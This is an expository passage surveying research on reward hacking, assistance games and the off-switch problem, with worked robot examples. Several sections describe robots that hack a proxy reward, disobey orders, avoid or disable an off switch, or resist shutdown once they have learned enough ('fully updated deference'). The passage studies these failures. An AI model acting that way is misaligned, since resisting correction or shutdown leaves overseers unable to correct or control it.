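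Pan and colleagues tried to detect reward hacking by comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and treating large differences as a sign of hacking. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, each detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) define reward hacking relative to the trusted policy, as Liu and colleagues explain. The proxy must have some positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that the trusted policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a policy with lower true reward than the trusted one. This definition is more forgiving than the one by Skalse and colleagues, because a proxy's flaws count only if the person ends up worse off than under the trusted policy.

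To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

$$J(\pi, \tilde r) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

$J(\pi, \tilde r)$ is the average proxy reward of the new policy $\pi$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the trusted policy. $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ describe how often the new and trusted policies take each action in each situation. The distance $\chi^2$ is very large if the new policy often does something that the trusted policy rarely does. The penalty shrinks as the correlation approaches 1.

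Liu and colleagues' method of training against the worst reward with a given correlation leads to a similar formula. They rescale the proxy so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the trusted policy, and write $\bar r$ for the new policy's average on that scale. The new policy's gain in true reward over the trusted policy, measured in standard deviations, is then at least

$$\rho\,\bar r - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) - \bar r^2}$$

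We can try this on a simpler version of the table-clearing robot.

| What the robot does | How often the trusted policy does it | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the dishes on the table | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Clears the table carefully | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| Sweeps the dishes onto the floor | 1% | 1.2 | −3 |

The correlation is 0.73, since the two rewards disagree only about the rare sweeps. A robot that maximises the proxy will always sweep. According to the formula, always clearing the table carefully is at least 0.56 standard deviations better than the trusted policy. Always sweeping could be as much as 5.7 standard deviations worse, and in this example it is. A robot that compares these guarantees will choose careful clearing, even though it has never seen the true rewards.

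On five simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case results than the one by Laidlaw and colleagues. Its average results were also higher and more consistent over a wide range of correlations.

The guarantee applies only to policies that never do anything the trusted policy never does. If the trusted policy had never cleared a table carefully, the guarantee would not cover a robot that started to do so. Using the guarantee also requires estimating the correlation without access to the true reward. Fluri and colleagues found that a learned reward with low error can lead to a policy with high regret even when training penalises departures from a trusted policy.

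### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in a reward have little effect on what an agent learns, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how training changes the probability of each output a language model could produce. Their theory covers a simplified model with a single input and exact updates. In its simplest case, the push towards an output $y$ is

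$$\pi(y)\,\big(\tilde r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $\tilde r(y)$ its proxy reward and $\bar r$ the current average proxy reward. If the model gives an already poor output the wrong low score, it usually does no harm, because training moves away from below-average outputs anyway. An error on a very unlikely output also has little effect, because the push is proportional to the output's probability. However, the probability that counts as low enough shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so this is no protection against a long search that eventually finds the sweeps.

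An error in the learned reward can help if it undervalues a mediocre result. Suppose the table-clearing robot clears half the table 50% of the time, the whole table 1% of the time and nothing the rest of the time. If the true rewards for these results are 0.5, 1 and 0, the robot's average true reward is 0.26.

| Reward for clearing half the table | Push towards half | Push towards all |
|---|---|---|
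| 0.5, the true reward | 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.26) = 0.12 | 0.01 × (1 − 0.26) = 0.0074 |
| 0, an error | 0.5 × (0 − 0.01) = −0.005 | 0.01 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.0099 |

With the correct reward, training pushes the robot 16 times as strongly towards clearing half the table as towards clearing all of it. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near such a mediocre result for an arbitrarily long time. With the error in the reward, training instead moves the robot away from clearing half the table and towards clearing all of it.

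They also developed measures of a reward model's accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These were typically better than ordinary accuracy at predicting how well a language model would perform after training, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. Whether an error helps or hurts depends on what the agent already does. Rewarding partial progress helped in Enduro, but Shang and colleagues found that rewarding partly correct answers can hold back a language model that already produces them much more often than fully correct ones.

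## Assistance games: a shared reward that only the person knows

In most methods so far, the robot first learns a reward and then optimises it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the person and the robot as two players in one game, in which the robot learns and helps at the same time. They start from two faults in plain inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

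One fault is that IRL recovers the person's reward, which a robot shouldn't simply adopt. If an owner's behaviour every morning shows that she wants coffee, a robot that adopted her reward would want coffee too. This is easy to repair by giving the robot the fixed objective of getting her what she wants. When it learns that she wants coffee, it will then bring her some.

The other fault is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the owner does the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Watching her make a quick cup of coffee is a poor way to learn how, because the robot never finds out where she keeps the spare coffee or what to do if the pot has stood on the hot plate too long. A good teacher would explain the steps and let the robot try, even if the first cups were bad, and a good pupil would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. IRL has no place for any of this, because the robot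 only watches the owner do the task.

### The game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game, which later authors usually call an *assistance game*, has these parts:

$$M = \langle \mathcal S,\ \{\mathcal A^H, \mathcal A^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma\rangle$$

- $\mathcal S$ is the set of world states, and $\mathcal A^H$ and $\mathcal A^R$ are the actions open to the person and the robot.
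- $T$ gives the probability of each next state, which depends on what both of them do.
- $\Theta$ is the set of things she might want. Each $\theta$ in it fixes a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$.
- $P_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting state and of $\theta$.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

At the start, the person observes $\theta$ and the robot doesn't, although both know $P_0$. At every step, both see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the rules require neither, because a better-informed robot gets more reward for both of them.

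The robot has no desires of its own, which distinguishes the game from the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer tries to design incentives for an employee who does. The robot does the wrong thing only if it lacks information or calculates badly.

The definition also assumes that the person's reward is fixed and that she knows it. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that inference from choices can fail when people are still finding out what they want. In their version, the robot helps someone playing a bandit game, in which she repeatedly chooses among options and has to discover their payoffs by trying them.

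### Why the robot's belief is enough

Games in which two partners hold different information are usually very hard to solve, because each has to reason about everything the other may have seen. The general problem is NEXP-complete, and the known algorithms for it take doubly exponential time. A CIRL game is easier because $\theta$ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't.

Suppose a coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule, such as "add spinach if you want salad, and wait if you want soup". The person follows the rule for her own $\theta$. The coordinator is now the only decision-maker, and has to plan without seeing the whole state. This is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard problem with many existing algorithms. Its hidden state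 is the world state together with $\theta$, so there are only $|\mathcal S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this reduction loses nothing. It follows that some optimal pair of policies depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's posterior over $\theta$. As long as the robot has updated that posterior correctly, it doesn't need to store the history of actions.

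The coordinator is a device for the proof. The resulting policies are the best that the person and the robot could do if they agreed on a complete plan before the person learned $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow her half of the plan.

### Paperclips and staples

Their main example is small enough to check by hand. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially treats all values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The person moves first and can make two items, in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each, and the game ends.

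Since the robot can't learn anything after its only move, its best policy is to maximise reward under the average $\theta$ in its posterior. An owner who ignored the robot would make two staples whenever $\theta$ was below 0.5. The robot would then know only that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, so it would act as if $\theta$ were 0.25 and make 90 staples.

Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly better.

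| She makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 points on her own move and gains 4.1 on the robot's. One of each is therefore her best move, though an IRL robot would interpret it as a mistake or as proof that she values the two equally.

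The same calculation gives the range of $\theta$ in which she should make one of each. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth $92(1-\theta)$, while one of each followed by 50 of each is always worth 51. These are equal at $\theta = 41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is $51/92$, or about 0.554. In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each throughout that range, whereas an expert who ignored the robot would do so only at exactly 0.5.

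This proves that expert demonstrations can be the wrong way to teach, even when the robot expects them. In this example, though, the loss is small on average. Across all values of $\theta$, the pair earns an average of 69 points when she ignores the robot and about 69.3 when she teaches it, because for most values her favourite item is also the right one to teach with.

### Showing the robot around

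Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a bigger effect in a simulated navigation task. In the first half, the person steers a robot around a grid while the robot observes. In the second half, the robot starts in a random cell and acts alone. The reward is a weighted sum of features, each strongest near its own point on the grid.

An expert demonstration goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The researchers' alternative picks the trajectory $\xi$ that maximises

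$$\theta^{\top}\phi(\xi) - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\xi)\rVert^2$$

The first term is her reward along the way. In the second, $\phi_\theta$ holds the feature totals the robot would expect on average from somebody who wants $\theta$. The larger $\eta$ is, the more reward she gives up to match that expectation. On a map with two good areas, this demonstration visits both.

With 500 randomly drawn rewards and either 3 or 10 features, the instructive demonstrations led to significantly lower regret and more accurate estimates of the reward. They worked best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise in the person's choices. If it thought her actions were random, it learned nothing from them. If it thought they were perfect, too many different rewards would have produced the same path for her demonstration to distinguish between them.

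A program played the person here, and it knew which inference method the robot used. Real users know much less about their robots. Still, the result suggests that people who get used to a robot that learns from demonstrations will start to exaggerate their actions to help it learn, and that a designer who assumes ordinary expert behaviour will then misread them.

### Learning first, or learning on the job

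Both of these examples keep the two-phase arrangement, in which the robot learns and then works alone. In a full assistance game, a single policy covers both learning and acting. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares the two arrangements. Combining the phases lets the robot do useful work while it is still unsure, and save its questions until the answers matter.

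Suppose the owner wants either soup or salad. Both need toast and chopped tomatoes, but only the salad needs spinach. A robot that has to determine the reward before acting must first ask which she wants. An assistance robot can toast the bread and chop the tomatoes, since she needs both either way, and then look in the fridge. If there is a 30% chance that the spinach has run out, there is a 30% chance that soup is the only option and the robot doesn't need to ask. She may also take out the spinach herself in the meantime, which would show the robot that she wants salad.

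Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, raise a related objection to learning first. Designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when the person is least sure what information would help.

The two-phase arrangement lets people test a finished reward before anything depends on it, whereas an assistance policy mixes what the robot believes with what it does. The arrangement is also far easier to compute, because a robot in an assistance game has to plan for all the beliefs it might come to hold when deciding whether to ask now or later.

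### Shrinking the calculation

Even after the reduction to a single decision-maker, the number of choices at each step grows exponentially with the number of possible $\theta$. The coordinator picks a rule that assigns the person an action for every possible $\theta$. There are $|\mathcal A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ such rules, and each can be paired with any of the robot's actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a kitchen example in which each player can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With ten candidate recipes, there would be $4^{10} \times 4$, or about 4.2 million, choices at every step.

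Almost all of those rules are silly, and Malik and colleagues found a way to skip them. Each robot plan the program evaluates already specifies how the robot would respond to anything the person does. Since she knows $\theta$, the program can work out her best action for each $\theta$ directly, without trying every rule. It then has to search only the robot's own actions, of which there are four in this kitchen. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal. In their experiments, this change made exact methods several orders of magnitude faster.

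The shortcut also removes the assumption that the person never makes mistakes, which the original reduction needed for the robot's policy to be optimal. The new calculation works with any model in which her choices depend on how good each action is in the long run, including noisily rational choice.

### Reading between the actions

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) studied what the person and the robot should expect of each other. In principle, the person has to think about what the robot believes, the robot has to think about what she thinks it believes, and so on forever. Fisac and colleagues borrow a solution from research on human teaching, which is to look for two habits that fit together. The person is *pedagogic*, meaning that she considers what the robot will conclude from her actions when she chooses them. The robot is *pragmatic*, meaning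 that it interprets her actions on the assumption that she chose them this way. Inverse reward design has a similar structure, with a written reward in place of an action.

Her noisily rational choice now depends on what the robot will do next:

$$P(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the robot's current belief, and $Q$ is the total reward the team can expect from this point on if she takes action $a^H$ and the robot takes $a^R$. The robot uses this same formula as the likelihood when it updates its belief with Bayes' rule. $Q$ depends on how the robot will interpret her actions, and that interpretation depends on $Q$, so the program has to find values that are consistent with each other. It does this one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the task.

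In one of the kitchen examples, the person wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. At her second turn, she waits. A literal robot, which assumes that she acts as if it already knew her goal, learns little from this and never discovers its error. A pragmatic robot sees the same actions but reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used that turn to add the spinach, so it switches to soup.

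With four possible recipes, the pair cooked the right one this often:

| How reliably the person chooses | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Always the best action | 71% | 100% |

The simulated person behaved exactly as each robot assumed, so these figures measure what a person and a robot could gain if they understood each other perfectly. Real pairs might settle on different conventions. If the person has a red and a blue button, she can press blue to mean either the blue object or the red one, as long as both players expect the same meaning. People tend to pick the obvious convention, but the robot has no mathematical reason to prefer it. Solving the equations also remains intractable in general, which limited assistance games to toy kitchen problems for several years.

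### Helping to build a house

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier games had fewer than 20. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, while an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Every correct placement or removal of a block earns both players 1 point, and every incorrect one loses them 1.

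They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts a policy by trial and error. It learned to build a house well when it could see the plan, but without the plan it learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so the clearest signal in the data was to stop placing blocks. The reward also depended on what the person did, which added noise.

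One attempted fix was to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed. This helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the result is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

AssistanceZero separates working out what the person wants from deciding what to do about it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. That kind of search needs to know what each move will earn and what happens next, and in an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal. The researchers therefore train one network to make four predictions from the history of the game:

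1. which actions look promising for the assistant,
2. how much reward the rest of the game will bring,
3. which type of block belongs at each location, and
4. what the person will do next.

The search uses the third and fourth predictions to fill in what the assistant can't see. The network gives a probability to each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers in all, rather than a probability to each of the $10^{400}$ houses. This makes the problem manageable, but the network represents each location's probabilities separately.

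The table shows averages over 1,000 games with a simulated person, on houses that did not appear in training.

| Assistant | Actions by the person | Share of the house finished | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 71% | – |
| PPO | 203 | 72% | 0% |
| PPO with several aids | 191 | 74% | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 80% | 27% |

Switching off the search after training didn't change the results, so the advantage comes from what the network learned. The assistant therefore doesn't need extra computing time during play.

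The quality of an assistant trained with a simulated person depends on how accurate the simulation is. Models that assumed near-optimal behaviour built much faster than real people and predicted people's actions badly. Models that copied recordings of five people predicted actions well but built too slowly, because their small errors accumulated. The best compromise used the copied behaviour as a starting point for a search. This simulated person took 245 actions alone and 179 with an AssistanceZero assistant. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, the way developers first train chatbots, only reduced the number to 241.

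In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human helper's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the others.

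The assistant had learned what breaking a block usually indicates about the plan, and no one had programmed its response. This is a good demonstration that the framework can produce sensible behaviour well beyond toy problems. However, it solves only half of the original game, because the assistant learns the best response to a simulated person who follows a fixed policy and never adapts her teaching to the robot. Training also relied on a collection of house plans from which the program could calculate the true reward, and nobody has such a collection for most of what people want from a household robot.

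### Agreement in a single round

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a class of assistance games that are easy to solve exactly, with a block-building task as the example. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds a block, and then the robot adds another. She wants either a squat shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, with one block at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

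Suppose she wants the squat shape, and the robot gives that a probability of only 20%. She puts her block at the side. A literal robot reasons that someone who wanted the squat shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. If $b$ is its earlier probability for the squat shape, the new one is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

which comes to 33%. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts its block on top. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have added one at the side, which also makes the tall shape. Whenever $b$ starts below one third, she has no way to get what she wants, however rational the robot takes her to be.

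A pragmatic robot reasons one round further. If the person had wanted the tall shape, she could have placed her block on top without losing any reward, and the robot would have understood her at once. She didn't, so the robot infers that she wants the squat one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this extra round gives the best possible pair of policies if each goal has a signal that no other goal shares and the person loses no reward by signalling. The calculation then takes about as long as planning for a known goal. The paperclip game doesn't meet the second condition, because a person at 0.49 has to give up a little reward to make herself clear.

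Some researchers doubt that pragmatic robots are a good idea, because these robots depend on the person intending to teach. In the block example, if 20% of owners want the squat shape, the literal robot always builds the tall one and is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right with owners who signal. With owners who place the first block without thinking about the robot, it is right only 60% of the time, because half of those who want the tall shape happen to start at the side and get the wrong one. Overall, the pragmatic robot is right more often than the literal one if more than half of the owners signal.

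Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer the doubt differently. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and that this gives people more control over the outcome. An owner who discovers that starting on top reliably gets her the tall shape can keep doing it. Such a discovery wouldn't help her with a literal robot that had already chosen a shape. The argument is plausible, but they have tested the method only in this two-shape simulation, and nobody has yet tried it with people.

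### Waiting for a revealing move

A robot can also create situations in which a person's ordinary behaviour helps reveal her goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, call a situation a *critical decision point* if different goals would lead her to act differently next. Their robot plans a few moves ahead to look for such situations, and weighs reaching them against making progress on the task.

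They tested this on 30 recipes that share many steps, with the person and the robot taking turns. The robot tends to start with steps that suit many dishes, such as fetching a spoon or some water, which leaves the person the steps that distinguish the dishes. If the ingredients for both a salad and a stew are on the table, her putting the kale in the bowl or in the pan is strong evidence of which dish she wants.

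In simulation, a recipe took 18.7 steps on average if neither the person nor the robot wasted a move. The new method added 0.70 steps. A robot that chose its moves mainly for information gain added 7.02, because it committed to specific ingredients too early, and one that updated its beliefs without planning to learn added 11.0. Information gain had worked well for choosing questions, where a wrong guess wastes only an answer. Here the robot learns by taking steps in the recipe itself, so a wrong guess adds an ingredient that doesn't belong.

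The simulated cooks followed recipes that the robot had trained on, which favours any method that relies on knowing what each goal looks like. The researchers also ran two case studies on a physical robot arm, with one of the researchers as the cook. Their method wasted one step in the first and three in the second, while the alternatives wasted between seven and ten.

### When the goal is not on the list

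All of these robots begin with a set of possible goals that contains the right one. In a real kitchen the possible goals are open-ended, and the robot can't infer one that its set leaves out. One way to avoid listing goals is to train an assistant to increase a person's ability to control her surroundings, as *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) does. This should help her with whatever she is trying to do.

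*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the list but lets it change as the task goes on. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick, and a language model uses a description of the scene to propose things she might be doing, such as opening the oven. Once the oven is open, it proposes putting food in. The program collects independent proposals until at most 5% of them have come up only once, then drops those and keeps the rest.

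For each goal on the list, the program calculates how the arm should move and compares that with her joystick movements. Goals that match her movements gain probability. If a goal passes 80%, the robot starts to help, but its command makes up only a tenth of the arm's motion, so she can always overrule it. No goal can rise above 95%, so the robot can still switch to a different one. If her movements point away from every goal on the list, the robot treats her goal as unknown and returns full control to her.

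Twelve people tried the system on a physical arm, along with plain joystick control and two other kinds of assistance. Eleven preferred the system. They succeeded about as often as with the joystick alone and took about as long overall, but they spent less of that time steering. One of the other systems also uses a language model to infer the person's goal, and then carries out the whole task by itself. It often inferred the wrong goal, so people had to override it.

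The 5% rule measures only how thoroughly the program has sampled the language model's guesses, so the person's actual goal may not be among them. When it isn't, she has to do the job herself. The robot records how she did it, and the language model uses the recording to write a new skill. In a scene for which the robot had no skills, participants steered the arm through each task the first time, and by the third attempt all of them succeeded with less steering.

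## The off switch: when an uncertain robot defers

The joystick robot hands control back to its user because its designers programmed it to, but a robot that plans for itself may have a reason to keep control. Almost any fixed goal is harder to achieve once the robot is switched off, so a capable planner would disable the switch if it could, even if nobody had programmed it to preserve itself. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about the goal can remove this incentive.

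### Three moves

The robot is considering one action, such as driving a new route to the shed. The person knows what the action is worth to her, $U$, but the robot has only probabilities for the possible values of $U$. As in any assistance game, the robot's reward is the same as hers. It moves first and has three options:

- **Act** at once, which is worth $U$. Disabling the switch or otherwise bypassing her counts as acting.
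- **Switch itself off**, which is worth 0.
- **Wait**, after telling her what it plans to do. She then lets it go ahead, for $U$, or switches it off, for 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A rational person would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Waiting is never worse with a rational person, whatever the robot believes about $U$. The proof takes three steps:

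1. If the robot waits, she lets it proceed only when $U$ is positive, so the result is the larger of $U$ and 0.
2. For every possible $U$, that result is at least as good as acting, which gives $U$, and at least as good as switching off, which gives 0.
3. The same must therefore hold for the averages:

$$\mathbb E[\max(U, 0)] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb E[U],\, 0\big)$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do without her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad. Even if the robot puts the probability of a good action at 99%, waiting gains 0.1 points on average, because she will stop the one bad action in a hundred.

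The result closely resembles a theorem about information, which holds that a decision-maker can't expect to lose by learning something for free before choosing. Here the robot learns from the person's decision whether $U$ is positive. Waiting helps only because her decision depends on $U$. If she let the robot proceed 70% of the time whatever it was planning, waiting would be worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, less than the 2 it expects from acting, and the robot would have no reason to keep its off switch.

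### When the person can be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler a big red off switch, because it is fairly clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of how well the car is doing.

In the numerical example, suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. The robot now gets the 10 points for a good action only if she allows it, and loses 10 if she allows a bad one. Waiting is worth $6(1 - e) - 4e = 6 - 10e$.

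| The robot's belief | Acting | Waiting | Waiting is better while |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure of +10, otherwise −10 | 2 | 6 − 10e | e is below 0.40 |
| 95% sure of +10, otherwise −10 | 9 | 9.5 − 10e | e is below 0.05 |
| 95% sure of +10, otherwise −100 | 4.5 | 9.5 − 14.5e | e is below 0.34 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only if the chance that the person errs is lower than the chance that the action is bad. It therefore becomes less inclined to defer as it grows more confident that the action is good. The last row shows that a confident robot may still defer if the possible loss is very large. Deferring also depends on how many points the robot loses by asking. With a person who never errs, the first robot would wait as long as it lost less than 4 points by asking, but the second would wait only if it lost less than half a point.

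The value of deferring also depends on which kind of error the person makes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general formula in which the person's error rate can differ between good and bad actions. If an anxious owner stops every bad action and half of the good ones, waiting is worth 3 points to the 60% robot, so it still defers. If an inattentive owner approves everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting, so the robot has no reason to prefer waiting.

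Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a noisily rational person, whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is how quickly that probability rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions respond to what she wants. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and is zero if her decisions don't depend on $U$. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

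Too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful. A robot that can propose only one of ten routes needs some idea of which one its user would like, and if it regards all ten as equally doubtful, it can only pick at random. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

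### Obedience and good judgement

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can follow or ignore a person's orders. Suppose the owner has told the garden robot to take the gravel on three mornings. Starting from even odds and with $\beta = 0.2$, as before, the robot is now 95% sure that she minds about the grass. On the fourth morning she tells it to cross the lawn. Its confidence falls only to 88%, and it calculates that crossing the lawn is worth 4.2 points on average and taking the gravel 8, so if it maximises expected reward, it will disobey her.

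Milli and colleagues prove that, on average, such a robot never does worse than one that follows every order. The two do equally well only if the first robot also always obeys, which happens only if the person always gives the best order. A robot that must follow every order cannot correct the person's mistakes.

The proof assumes that the robot's model is right. That assumption would fail if the gravel were flooded on the fourth morning and the robot had no feature for water. In simulations with ten features, robots that lacked some of them disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, and eventually did as well as possible. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is much safer to give a robot too many features than too few.

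They also suggest a way to detect missing features. If three routes differ only in spending 0, 5 or 10 seconds on grass, no weight on grass makes the middle route better than both others. An owner who orders it has made a mistake or cares about something the robot doesn't measure. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and counts how many its features can explain when each is considered separately. Unless it can explain nearly all of them, it keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

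The check relies on a robot that acts on the single reward that best fits the orders. A robot that averages over its whole posterior does better in theory, but it may disobey even a sensible first order if its prior strongly favors a different action. Its decisions also change if its value for the person's reliability is wrong, while the simpler robot's don't.

### A mistake in the robot's own reward

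A robot can also misunderstand its orders in ways a trial period won't reveal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. When the person orders the good action, the robot takes the order to mean what it would have done anyway. It therefore passes the trial perfectly and goes on performing the bad action indefinitely.

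His main example is a programming error that reverses a sign. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one. The risky one is worth 2 points to half of all people and −50 to the other half, and only the person knows which applies to her. In 10% of robots, the error turns the −50 into +54. Such a robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she says, and it ignores an order to shut down for the same reason. In 5% of all cases, a person loses 50 points because of a faulty robot. That is an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than anyone can gain, so she would be better off without the robot.

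Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order would solve this version of the problem. She could order the safe action and press the switch if the robot started on the risky one, for an average of 0.9 points. But if the faulty robot can find a path on which she can't press the switch, it will take that path. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't reliably help. If the reward is large, a working robot will shut itself down too. If the reward only matches what the robot would otherwise have earned, even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the robot avoid it.

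None of this contradicts the theorems, which assume that the robot has the right probabilities for what she wants. Carey objects that people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, so the switch shouldn't depend on the design being free of mistakes. In principle, a robot could also be uncertain about errors in its own code, but he considers reasoning about everything that might be wrong intractable. He recommends a small shutdown module whose code people can verify, in a robot that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one.

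### After the robot has learned all it can

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision about the switch. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

Suppose the person errs 20% of the time, so that waiting is worth 4 points to the 60% robot. If the robot could learn exactly what she wants by watching her for a week, it would take the action only if it was good, which is worth 6 points. A robot that expects to learn this much has a reason to keep her away from the switch today.

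The essay *updated deference* develops this into a general objection called "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as MIRI's response to Russell's group at Berkeley. A robot defers because it thinks the person knows something about its goal that it doesn't. But if her behaviour reveals what she knows, the robot would do better to learn it from her and then pursue the goal without her. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it may resist shutdown before then.

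One possible reply is that a robot that has correctly learned what people want no longer needs an off switch. *updated deference* accepts this if the robot's starting assumptions guarantee that the evidence will lead it to the right goal, but nobody knows how to write down such assumptions. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the danger with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. This AI has reason to ask people which colours they like, but no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips.

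Another reply is to prevent the robot from learning too much. The essay considers two ways of doing so and rejects both:

- The robot could believe that people's behaviour says little about the right goal. But then it would have no reason to think that their decision to switch it off was a good one.
- The robot could have uncertainty that no observation can resolve. It would eventually stop looking for evidence and maximise the average of the remaining goals, just as it would maximise a fixed goal.

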